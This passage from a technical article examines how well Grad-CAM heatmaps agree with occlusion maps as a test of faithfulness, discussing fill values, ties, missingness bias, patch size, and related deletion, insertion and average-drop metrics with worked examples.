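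The fill can change the result considerably. In the example above, covering a patch set its cell to zero in both channels. Suppose the fill instead produced an activation of 1 in both channels. Covering the top right cell of network A would remove 3 points and add 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the score wouldn't change. Covering the top left cell would remove 8 points and add 2 − 1 = 1. The falls in score would be 7, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation would be 0.77 instead of 0.32 for the same network and heatmap.

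The choice of fill may matter less for comparing methods than for judging a single heatmap. Hesse and colleagues repeated their test with zero, random and blurred fills. The zero-fill ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the random-fill ranking and 0.96 with the blurred-fill ranking. These figures compare the order of the methods' average scores, so they don't show how much the correlation for one image changes with the fill.

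### Score or probability

Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, but a test of Grad-CAM should usually record the raw class score, because Grad-CAM takes its gradients from that score. The two can rank patches differently, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

Hesse and colleagues always measured the fall in the raw score, but computed the heatmaps from either the raw score or the probability. Using the probability lowered the correlation for almost every method on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Part of this decrease may come from comparing heatmaps that explain the probability with an occlusion map based on the raw score.

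### Negative values and ties

Occlusion maps contain negative values wherever covering a patch raises the score. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values in the heatmap to zero, which creates ties and lowers the rank correlation even when the unrectified map is exact. In the earlier example of ears and grass, the unrectified map is 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The drop in score from removing each cell equals its value, so the correlation is 1. After ReLU, the heatmap is 3, 0, 0 and 0, the last three cells share the rank 2, and the correlation drops to 0.82.

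The signs of the two maps can be handled consistently in two ways. Comparing the unrectified heatmap with the signed occlusion map tests evidence both for and against the class. Setting negative values in both maps to zero tests only the supporting evidence that the displayed heatmap is meant to show. Taking absolute values is riskier because it treats evidence against the class as support. Hesse and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.255 to 0.125 for integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline, one of the best methods in their comparison, but helped some of the weaker methods.

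Ties also affect the calculation. Textbooks often give the shortcut $1 - 6\sum_m d_m^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_m$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks and $n$ is the number of patches, but it is exact only without ties. For network A it gives 0.35 instead of 0.32. Code that breaks ties by cell order would give 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which of the two bottom cells comes first. If a heatmap is zero everywhere, all its cells tie and the correlation is undefined. Leaving such images out of the average can make a method look better than it is, so a report should include how many there were and how they were handled.

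### The original experiment

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a fully faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could read. They therefore ask only for local faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should be accurate near the image being explained. To measure this, they need a reference explanation that is already locally faithful, and they call image occlusion "one obvious choice".

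The Grad-CAM paper reports the rank correlation between occlusion maps and the maps of five methods, averaged over the 2,510 images in the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set. The five included Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail from guided backpropagation, and c-MWP, which the paper also compared with Grad-CAM in the pointing game.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
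| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the original model than earlier methods.

The result supports a modest version of that claim. Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches agreed with occlusion better than guided backpropagation's did. Occlusion maps are specific to a class, so guided backpropagation would be expected to do worse because its images barely depend on the class. The sharp detail in Guided Grad-CAM makes the images more informative to look at, but it raised the correlation by only 0.007.

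### Details the paper leaves out

Selvaraju and colleagues don't state the patch size, stride or fill value behind the averages, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess them. The preference for 35-pixel patches comes from the one-image comparison, and the 2019 version of the paper no longer contains it. If they computed one value per pixel, as in that comparison, the 2,510 images would have needed about 126 million forward passes at 224 × 224 pixels, so they may well have used a larger stride.

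Selvaraju and colleagues also don't say whether the averages come from VGG-16, AlexNet or both. They fine-tuned both networks on PASCAL VOC 2007 for the group of experiments that includes the faithfulness test. Many images in this dataset contain several kinds of object, but the researchers don't specify which class's score they tracked. The type of output is unclear too, because they write of differences in "CNN scores", while Hesse and colleagues describe the same experiment as measuring falls in probability.

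The averages come without any measure of how much the correlation varied from image to image. An average of 0.254 could mean that nearly every image had a correlation of about 0.25, or that many had 0.7 and many others were negative. The second case would matter a great deal to anyone relying on a single heatmap. Because a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the standard error of an average over 2,510 independent images is at most about 0.02. The gap of 0.086 between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.007 between Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM could easily be.

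CAM's score of 0.208 has a more serious problem. CAM cannot explain a standard VGG-16 or AlexNet, so the score almost certainly comes from a modified and retrained network. The paper doesn't say this about the occlusion test, but an appendix says CAM needed such changes for a comparison of heatmaps on PASCAL VOC 2012. If the researchers correlated CAM's maps with occlusion maps from the modified network, the test compared methods on different networks. If they used occlusion maps from the original network, they tested explanations of one network against the behaviour of another.

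Either way, the gap of 0.046 isn't evidence that Grad-CAM's formula is more faithful than CAM's. On a network where CAM can be applied, the two methods give the same map apart from the ReLU and a constant factor, and the factor has no effect on ranks. A fair comparison would also run Grad-CAM on the modified network, where any remaining difference would come from the ReLU.

### Later results

In the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers repeated the test on a network that answers questions about images. The correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.60 ± 0.038 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 ± 0.038 for guided backpropagation. Both correlations are more than twice as high as for image classification, where Grad-CAM also scored higher, but the researchers don't explain the increase.

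For the same task, they also compared Grad-CAM's heatmaps with maps of where people had looked to answer the questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs. Because the reference maps come from people and not from the network, this correlation measures something closer to plausibility.

*Bounded logit attention* (2021) reports a test modelled on the original occlusion experiment. It compares heatmaps with maps from LIME, which hides random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, with one coefficient per patch. The test used 1,000 random patterns per image and 32 × 32 pixel patches, which gave a 7 × 7 map that matched the heatmaps' grid. The rank correlation between CAM-type heatmaps and the LIME maps was moderate on two datasets and low on the third, so a result from one dataset may not carry over to another.

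Hesse and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet validation set. They divided each image into 16 patches and filled the occluded ones with zeros. They tested the network before and after further training on images with one random patch removed half of the time. This training is meant to ensure that the score falls because information is missing, not because the network was never trained on blank patches. The table shows the average correlation for some of the 23 methods.

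| Method | Original network | After training on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Absolute pixel gradients | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Pixel values times gradients | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM have identical figures because they give the same map at the last layer of a standard ResNet. On the original network, they did better than every other method in the comparison, which agrees with the lead Selvaraju and colleagues found for Grad-CAM. But 0.342 and 0.254 aren't directly comparable, because the datasets and networks differ and the patches probably do too.

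Training on masked images reduced Grad-CAM's correlation by almost a third, and integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline overtook it. The order of the methods was otherwise fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two versions of the test. The further training raised accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When the researchers removed the patch whose loss hurt accuracy most, the original network got 41.9% of images right and the retrained one 54.0%. The retrained network's features also seemed similar to the original's, but it is still a different network, so its correlation is only indirect evidence about the original's heatmaps.

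The correlation also depends on the type of network. It was higher for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50 and fell as ResNets got deeper. The highest value, 0.797, came from the built-in maps of BagNet-33, a network designed to classify images from small local features, which makes its decisions easier to trace to particular patches. The test can therefore produce much higher values than Grad-CAM achieves on a ResNet-50. However, BagNet-33 is less accurate, at 68.4% against 76.9% after the same training.

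## What a high or low occlusion correlation can mean

Grad-CAM's average correlation with occlusion was 0.254 in the original experiment and 0.342 on the ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues tested. To get a feel for such numbers, pick two patches of an image at random and check whether the heatmap and the occlusion map agree about which one matters more. Unrelated maps agree half of the time. If the two sets of values follow a roughly normal joint distribution with rank correlation $\rho$, they agree with probability

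$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\Big(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\Big)$$

This gives about 59% for a correlation of 0.254 and 62% for 0.342. Both are weak associations.

Such averages can still rank methods, because small differences become reliable over thousands of images, but they don't show that the best method is good enough. Rizzo and colleagues take a high correlation to mean high faithfulness, but neither they nor Selvaraju and colleagues say what value would count as high.

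The correlation for a single image is even harder to interpret. When two maps are unrelated, Spearman's correlation over $n$ patches has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.26 for 16 patches and 0.14 for 49. Neighbouring patches usually have similar values, so the standard deviation is larger in practice. A correlation of 0.25 from 16 patches of one image could easily be due to chance.

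### Floors and ceilings

A correlation is easier to interpret alongside a floor (the score of a map that contains no information about the network) and a ceiling (the score of a perfect heatmap).

When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people had looked, their baseline was a random map, which has a correlation of zero. They give no baseline for the occlusion test. A random map would be too easy to beat there, because objects tend to be near the centre of photographs and a map that simply highlights the centre may do well. Suppose an image has 4 × 4 patches, and covering the four central ones lowers the score most. A map that is 1 on those four patches and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of 0.75 with the occlusion map, although it uses no information from the network. Real photographs fit this pattern less neatly, but a centre map could still come close to Grad-CAM's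 average correlations.

An edge map of the image would be another useful baseline. Covering a detailed area changes an image more than covering clear sky, and many channels are also more active in detailed areas. The Grad-CAM and occlusion maps could therefore correlate because both highlight texture, even if they differ on which areas support the class.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) provides a precedent for such floors. Participants had to choose which of two partly covered copies of an image would activate part of a network more strongly. The researchers compared the participants with two rules that use no information about the network under study. One rule picks the copy with more of its main object visible. The other uses a model that predicts where people look, and picks the copy whose covered area would attract less attention.

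Even a perfect heatmap can have a correlation well below 1. Suppose an image has 49 patches, eight of them on the object, and covering each of the eight lowers the score by a clearly different amount. The other 41 have no real influence, but covering one still changes the score slightly, depending on the fill value. A perfect heatmap would rank the eight object patches correctly and be zero elsewhere. Its expected correlation with the occlusion map is only 0.64, because Spearman's correlation counts the random order of the background patches as disagreement.

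In this example, two occlusion maps made with different fills would have an expected correlation of 0.41, and the square root of 0.41 is 0.64. In general, if the errors in two occlusion maps are unrelated, the best correlation a heatmap can be expected to reach is roughly the square root of the correlation between the maps. If the maps share an error, this estimate of the ceiling is too high. Anyone who runs the occlusion test can estimate the ceiling by repeating the test with a different fill or slightly shifted patches. A heatmap's correlation of 0.25 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.3 and poor if it is 0.9.

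Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran a similar check on two other removal tests, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Insertion restores an image's pixels in the order of the heatmap, and deletion removes them in that order. The researchers varied the fill value and whether the test changed single pixels or 9 × 9 blocks. For a ResNet-50, the scores from different settings had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.94 for insertion and 0.85 to 0.96 for deletion. These correlations compare scores for whole heatmaps, so occlusion maps could still agree much less patch by patch.

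### Masked images are unlike the training images

An occlusion map records how a network responds to images with a blank square in them, and classifiers are rarely trained on such images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided 10,000 ImageNet images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more patches for a ResNet-50. For comparison, they used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. They removed the patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient.

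The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. They drifted towards a few classes that resemble the masking pattern, such as maze and crossword puzzle. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Given partly masked versions of a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the transformer predicted a flatworm or a sea slug. Jain and colleagues call the distortion caused by masking missingness bias. They also found it in VGG-16, and when they used average-colour or random fills instead of black.

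Most of these images had many missing patches, but an occlusion map covers only one at a time. A 16 × 16 patch is 0.5% of the image, so the bias should be far smaller. Still, most patches have little real influence, so a small artefact can change their ranking.

Distortion from the grey square can change the correlation only if it varies from one position to another. If the square lowered the class score by 0.5 points wherever it was, every value in the occlusion map would rise by 0.5 and the ranks would stay the same. In practice the distortion is likely to vary, since a grey square barely shows on a grey road but creates four sharp edges on a lawn.

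Jain and colleagues tested how much the fill affects explanations by computing LIME maps with eight fill colours and measuring how much the top patches overlapped for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the overlap was almost as low as between random maps. Ordinary occlusion maps should agree better because LIME hides many patches at once, but the result suggests that the highest achievable correlation may be low.

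Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found a similar sensitivity in RISE, which covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class probability the model gives the masked image. They used a ResNet-50 and filled the masked areas with black, grey, white, the average training colour or a blurred copy of the image. Depending on the fill, the map for one photograph highlighted either a bird's left wing or its feet.

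They then compared RISE with Grad-CAM by covering the most highlighted pixels first and measuring how the probability fell. For a photograph of a flamingo, RISE did better than Grad-CAM with the blurred fill and worse with the average colour. This is compatible with Hesse and colleagues' finding that the order of methods was stable across fills, because Hesse and colleagues compared averages over the whole validation set and the flamingo is a single image.

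A more natural fill tends to hide less. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images blurred all over. Brunke and colleagues warn that a weak blur can leave the class probability far above zero. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight fills and finds that replacing each segment with its own average colour hides less from the network than filling them all with one colour. The difference grows as the segments get smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform in colour.

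### Evidence that several patches share

Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the class score is the highest activation in a single channel. The channel's activation is 10 at the left dog, 9 at the right dog and 0 elsewhere, and covering a dog sets the activation there to 0. Covering only the left dog lowers the score from 10 to 9, covering only the right dog leaves it at 10, and covering both lowers it to 0.

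The occlusion map is therefore 1 at the left dog and 0 everywhere else, including the right dog. Grad-CAM highlights both dogs. The gradient is 1 at the left dog and 0 everywhere else, so its average is positive, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by that average. After normalisation, the heatmap is 1 at the left dog and 0.9 at the right one. If both activations were 10, covering either dog alone would not change the score, so the occlusion map would be 0 everywhere and the correlation would be undefined.

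The two maps reflect different facts about the network. The score currently depends on the left dog, but if that dog were removed, the right dog would almost make up for it. The Shapley value accounts for both facts by averaging each dog's contribution over the two orders in which the dogs could be added. The left dog adds 10 if it comes first and 1 if it comes last, for an average of 5.5. The right dog adds 9 or 0, for an average of 4.5. These shares are close to the heatmap's proportions, but that is partly luck, because Grad-CAM would highlight the right dog just as brightly if the network ignored that side of the image.

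*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the limitation in the same terms: occlusion estimates a patch's Shapley value using only the case in which every other patch is present.

Something similar probably happens with real images. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 images, with 32,768 new masks per run, and only 389 images gave nearly the same map every time. One image whose maps varied showed several goldfish. Each mask left about half of the image visible, so at least one fish was almost always in view. They suggest that this kept the probability high whatever the mask covered. With masks that left only about 10% visible, the maps converged. In an example from *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), ordinary occlusion found only one of several targets, while a version adjusted for unfamiliar masked inputs marked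 them all.

Covering regions together reveals shared evidence. Testing every pair of 49 patches would take 1,176 forward passes, but it is usually enough to cover each highlighted region separately and then all of them at once. For two regions $L$ and $R$, the quantity to look at is

$$O^c_{LR} - O^c_L - O^c_R$$

where each $O^c$ is the fall in the class score. For the two dogs, it is 10 − 1 − 0 = 9, and a positive value means that one region can stand in for the other. A negative value means that the score needs both. In the earlier example of ears and whiskers, removing either one costs 1 point and removing both also costs 1, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

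Covering more of the image also makes it less like the training images, so a large joint fall may be partly an artefact. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) handles the same problem in a related test by adding random masks as a control. The equivalent control for the occlusion test is to cover an equally large area of the background. If that lowers the score almost as much as covering both dogs, the joint fall is weak evidence about the dogs.

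### Patch size and the choice of output

Texture is shared evidence on a smaller scale. Suppose a cat's stripes fill 20 patches, and the score is 1 when at least five are visible and falls by 0.2 for each patch fewer than five. Covering any single patch has no effect, but a larger patch that hides 16 of them leaves four visible and lowers the score by 0.2. So for the same network and image, whether the stripes appear to affect the score depends on the patch size.

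Larger patches also hide several features at once, so *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends testing several sizes. It adds that small masks can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. Neither very large nor very small patches suit a coarse heatmap. With a 7 × 7 grid, four patches of 16 × 16 pixels fit inside each cell's square, and their values in the enlarged heatmap differ only because of interpolation. A correlation that changes sharply with patch size mostly reflects the scale of the evidence.

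Recording the class probability instead of the raw score can reverse the sign of a patch's value. Suppose a model has only two classes, "dog" and "ball", and both score 5. Covering the ball lowers the ball score to 1 and the dog score to 4.5. The raw dog score fell, so the ball supported "dog" a little. But the probability of "dog" rose from 0.5 to 0.97, so the occlusion map would show the ball as evidence against "dog". The test would then penalize a raw-score heatmap that correctly highlights the ball slightly.

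Saturation alone doesn't change the order of the patches if the other scores stay fixed, because the probability always moves in the same direction as the class score, however small the changes become. But rounding can create false ties. If "dog" leads its only rival by 20 points, and covering one patch lowers its score by 1 point while covering another lowers it by 2, single precision rounds both resulting probabilities to exactly 1.

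### Why an accurate heatmap can have a low correlation

Occlusion measures the effect of removing part of the input, whereas Grad-CAM combines one layer's feature maps with the effect of small changes to them. Covering a patch affects those maps through all the layers that compute them from the pixels, so it changes the activation of every cell whose receptive field includes the patch. In a ResNet-50, that can be the whole grid.

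In a standard ResNet, this can be written down exactly. The unrectified last-layer map $M^c$ adds up to the class score minus the bias, and the bias is the same for the whole image and the masked one. The fall in the score from covering patch $m$ is therefore

$$O^c_m = \sum_{i,j}\big(M^c_{ij}(I) - M^c_{ij}(I_{\setminus m})\big)$$

The sum runs over all cells, so it equals the value of the cell under the patch only if covering the patch sets that cell to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

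For example, suppose a heatmap has the values 4 at a dog's head, 5 at its neck and 1 at its tail, and the neck cell gets much of its information from the head. Covering the head sets its own cell to 0 and lowers the neck cell from 5 to 1, so the score falls by 8. Covering the neck lowers the score by 2, and covering the tail lowers it by 1. The heatmap ranks the neck highest and the occlusion map ranks the head highest, so their rank correlation is 0.5. Each heatmap value correctly gives what its cell adds to the score, but it would be a mistake to read the bright neck cell as evidence that the network used the neck's pixels.

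One can look for the source of a low correlation by running the occlusion test on the feature maps instead of the pixels, setting one cell at a time to zero in every channel, rerunning the remaining layers and recording the fall in the score. This takes one partial forward pass per cell and avoids the effects of fill colour and receptive fields, though the later layers may never have received such inputs in training. If a VGG-16 heatmap agrees with these falls but not with ordinary occlusion, the weights are probably reasonable and the low correlation comes from mapping cells to pixels. If it disagrees with both, averaging or saturation is a likely cause.

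For raw-score heatmaps at the last layer of a standard ResNet, the map before ReLU always matches these falls exactly. The gap between 1 and the correlation of 0.342 that Hesse and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM's weights. It must come from sources such as the ties that ReLU creates, the enlargement of the map and the effect of masking on earlier layers.

### Why a poor heatmap can have a high correlation

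The centre blob earlier in this section scored 0.75 because the object was in the middle. A heatmap could also score well by marking the object, even if it gets the network's use of the object wrong. Vandersmissen and Oramas provide some evidence that marking the object isn't enough to score well in practice. Across six explanation methods on a ResNet-50, insertion and deletion scores had correlations of −0.15 to 0.08 with success in the pointing game. But most of the methods hit the object in more than 80% of images, which leaves little variation to correlate with, and neither insertion nor deletion uses occlusion maps.

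A heatmap's smoothness can also affect its score. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the sparse, scattered maps from integrated gradients, and their average insertion score rose from 0.237 to 0.377. Blurring adds no information about the network, although it may make existing information easier to detect. Occlusion maps are smooth too, especially when the patches are large and overlap, so a coarse method like Grad-CAM may have an advantage over one that marks individual pixels.

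A stricter baseline would use a heatmap of the same image from a different network. Jain and colleagues did this with LIME maps, removing the patches that each map ranked highest and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. For a ResNet-50, they compared its own maps with maps from a ResNet-50 trained with a different random seed, maps from a vision transformer, and random maps. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of this network from noise. On the transformer, its own maps changed the predictions most often, followed by those from a copy trained with a different seed.

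The same comparison works for an occlusion correlation. If another network's heatmap correlates with this network's occlusion map as well as this network's own heatmap does, the correlation mostly reflects the photograph. Two good classifiers may rely on similar features, so a small gap between the two correlations doesn't prove that a heatmap is wrong. But a user shouldn't present the correlation as evidence about one network in particular.

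### The case for occlusion

Despite these problems, occlusion has an advantage over gradient methods because it changes the input and measures how the actual network responds. Each value in an occlusion map correctly records how the score changed when a particular patch was replaced with a particular fill. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the evidence is sound, and the uncertainty lies in interpreting a fall in the score as the importance of that part of the image. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) calls occlusion a crude form of sensitivity analysis that works "without tampering with the model". Occlusion also needs no gradients.

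*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) still uses occlusion as its baseline for faithfulness, because occlusion gives localised results and directly measures how the output changes when part of an image is removed. The paper fills masked areas with noise computed for each image, to keep the masked images closer to the images the network was trained on.

Occlusion also tends to fail for different reasons than Grad-CAM. Most of its errors come from fills and patches, while Grad-CAM's come from local slopes, averaging and enlargement. When agreement between the two clearly exceeds the floor, it is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between two gradient methods, which could both fail at the same saturated unit.

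### Repairing the occlusion map

The easiest improvement is to make several occlusion maps with different fills and use their disagreement as an estimate of the noise. Averaging the maps reduces artefacts that vary with the fill, but it still leaves background patches with no influence ranked in random order. Treating every drop in score smaller than the typical disagreement as zero solves this. In the example with 49 patches, the 41 background patches would then tie in both maps, and the perfect heatmap's correlation would rise from 0.64 to 1. The threshold should be set before looking at any heatmap's result.

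A more ambitious approach is to fill the patch with plausible content. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages the network's output over the likely values of the hidden pixels, given the rest of the image. This requires a model of how pixels depend on one another.

Image generators can now produce such content. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10% to 50% of patches that a heatmap ranked highest. They prompted it with the class that the network had ranked second, and counted a success only if the network switched to that class. With ordinary deletion, random maps often did about as well as real heatmaps on all four networks they tested, but repainting clearly separated the two. For convolutional networks, the ordinary fills ranked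 SmoothGrad first, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps produce speckled masks that confuse the network.

They also report that their ranking agrees better with human preferences, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Stable Diffusion can't draw every ImageNet class, so they restricted the repainting test to images whose second-ranked class it could draw. The prompt also adds evidence for a rival class, whereas an occlusion map should measure only the effect of removing evidence. Someone adapting the method for occlusion maps would want a neutral fill and would have to check that the generator hadn't painted the dog's ear back in.

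Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the masked image alone and correct the network's output. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean images predicted as class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images predicted as class $c$. If a network classifies half of the clean brain scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, $D$ is about 0.37. Without bias, it would be 0. This measure counts only predicted classes, so it can miss a bias that shifts scores without changing any prediction, which is often the only effect of masking a single patch.

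Their method, MCal, passes the class scores $z$ of a masked image through a linear correction $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on masked images matches the original prediction on clean ones. Unlike retraining on masked images, this leaves the network unchanged. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, although retraining did better on brain scans. The image experiments used a vision transformer, so it remains open how well MCal works for convolutional networks. Sridhar and colleagues also warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, $W$ and $b$ would have 1,001,000 parameters.

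The $b$ term of this correction doesn't affect the occlusion correlation, because adding it to the scores of every masked image shifts all the falls for a class by the same amount and leaves their ranks unchanged. Only $W$ can reorder the patches, by using the scores of the other classes. It could restore some of the dog score whenever the score for "crossword puzzle" jumps. But the correction is also fitted to recover the original prediction when the mask hides the dog itself, so it may shrink some of the falls that the occlusion map is supposed to measure.

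## Other tests that remove parts of the image

An occlusion map covers one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that several patches share. Other removal tests cover or keep many patches at once. Most of them measure one of two properties of a set of regions $S$, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define as

$$\text{Suff}(S) = p^c(I_S), \qquad \text{Necc}(S) = 1 - p^c(I_{\setminus S})$$

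Here $I_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible, $I_{\setminus S}$ is the image with those regions covered, and $p^c$ is the probability of class $c$. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be sufficient for the answer "dog" while neither is necessary. If a network needs both the ears and the whiskers to recognise a cat, each is necessary but neither is sufficient on its own. A heatmap can therefore rank regions well by one property and badly by the other.

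### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two most common tests in *RISE*, along with their random-mask method. They wanted an alternative to comparing heatmaps with human-drawn boxes. The deletion test has three steps.

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap values.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels in small steps, for example 1% of the image at a time, and run the network after each step.
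3. Plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from an uninformative image and restores the pixels in the same order. If $T_s$ is the set of pixels that the test has reached after $s$ of $n$ steps, the areas are approximately

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} p^c(I_{\setminus T_s}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} p^c(I_{T_s})$$

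Both lie between 0 and 1. A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good.

Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges, because an oval region restored onto a plain canvas could be classified as a balloon. For deletion, they replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

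These scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Grad-CAM's ReLU can set a large part of the heatmap to exactly zero, and the order within that part then depends on the sorting code. Many sorting routines keep tied pixels in reading order, so the test would remove those pixels from top to bottom. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

The scores also depend on what share of the pixels the curve covers. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies use all the pixels, but others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. A deletion curve that stops at 3.6% covers only the early part, where the probability is usually still high, so its average isn't comparable with that of a full curve. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) states that the first steps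 largely determine both scores.

### How one ranking can win and lose

Suppose a photograph has eight patches: the head and body of a dog on the left, the head and body of another dog on the right, and four patches of grass. The network gives "dog" a probability of 1 if the head and body of at least one dog are both visible, and 0 otherwise. One heatmap ranks the left dog's head and body highest, followed by the right dog's. Another ranks the two heads highest, followed by the two bodies.

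| Order of the patches | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Left head, left body, right head, right body, grass | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Left head, right head, left body, right body, grass | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The map that covers a whole dog does better on insertion, because two patches are enough to bring the probability to 1. It does worse on deletion, because the right dog is still intact after the left one is removed. With the map of the two heads, deletion breaks up both dogs in two steps, but insertion takes three steps to restore one. No ranking can be best at both tests here, since the best insertion score requires the first two patches to belong to the same dog and the best deletion score requires them to belong to different dogs.

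Something similar happens with real heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested its own explanation method with different grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, while its version of insertion starts from a black one. That is an argument about how reliable the network's responses are, not about whether necessity matters more than sufficiency.

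### Average drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a cheaper test that needs only two forward passes per image. It scales the heatmap to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it pixel by pixel, and runs the network on the darkened result. If $y_i$ is the probability of the class for image $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability after multiplication, the two measures over $N$ images are

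$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \text{IC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[o_i > y_i]$$

Average drop (AD) is the average percentage drop in probability, and lower is better. Increase in confidence (IC) is the percentage of images whose probability rises, and higher is better. If one image's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, AD is 12.5%, because a rise counts as a drop of zero, and IC is 50%.

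On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported an average drop of 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ aims to cover more of the object. In their example, three feature maps respond to parts of an object that fill 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 cells. Grad-CAM weights the maps 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts fade from the heatmap, while Grad-CAM++ highlights all three equally. Grad-CAM++ also keeps only positive gradients, and this change may matter more. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) compared the methods with a related measure, on which 1 means equal performance. Grad-CAM++ scored 1.24 and 1.27 against ordinary Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 and 1.01 against Grad-CAM with positive gradients.

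A lower average drop may mean only that a map covers more of the image. A map that is 1 everywhere returns the original photograph and has an average drop of zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless method. In two sets of results, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.15% and 0.38%, compared with 66.42% and 32.99% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM also increased the confidence on almost half of the images. Average drop therefore measures sufficiency without penalizing maps that highlight too much, whereas deletion and insertion at least require every map to rank all the pixels.

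Multiplication causes another problem, because a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.5 is dimmed rather than removed. Vandersmissen and Oramas point out that the changed colours can cause a wrong classification. They prefer a binary version that keeps the top half of the pixels unchanged and removes the rest. Across images, this version's scores correlated positively with insertion scores for all six explanation methods they studied (0.08 to 0.43), while the original version's correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.27. Keeping a fixed share of pixels also prevents a method from scoring well by highlighting everything.

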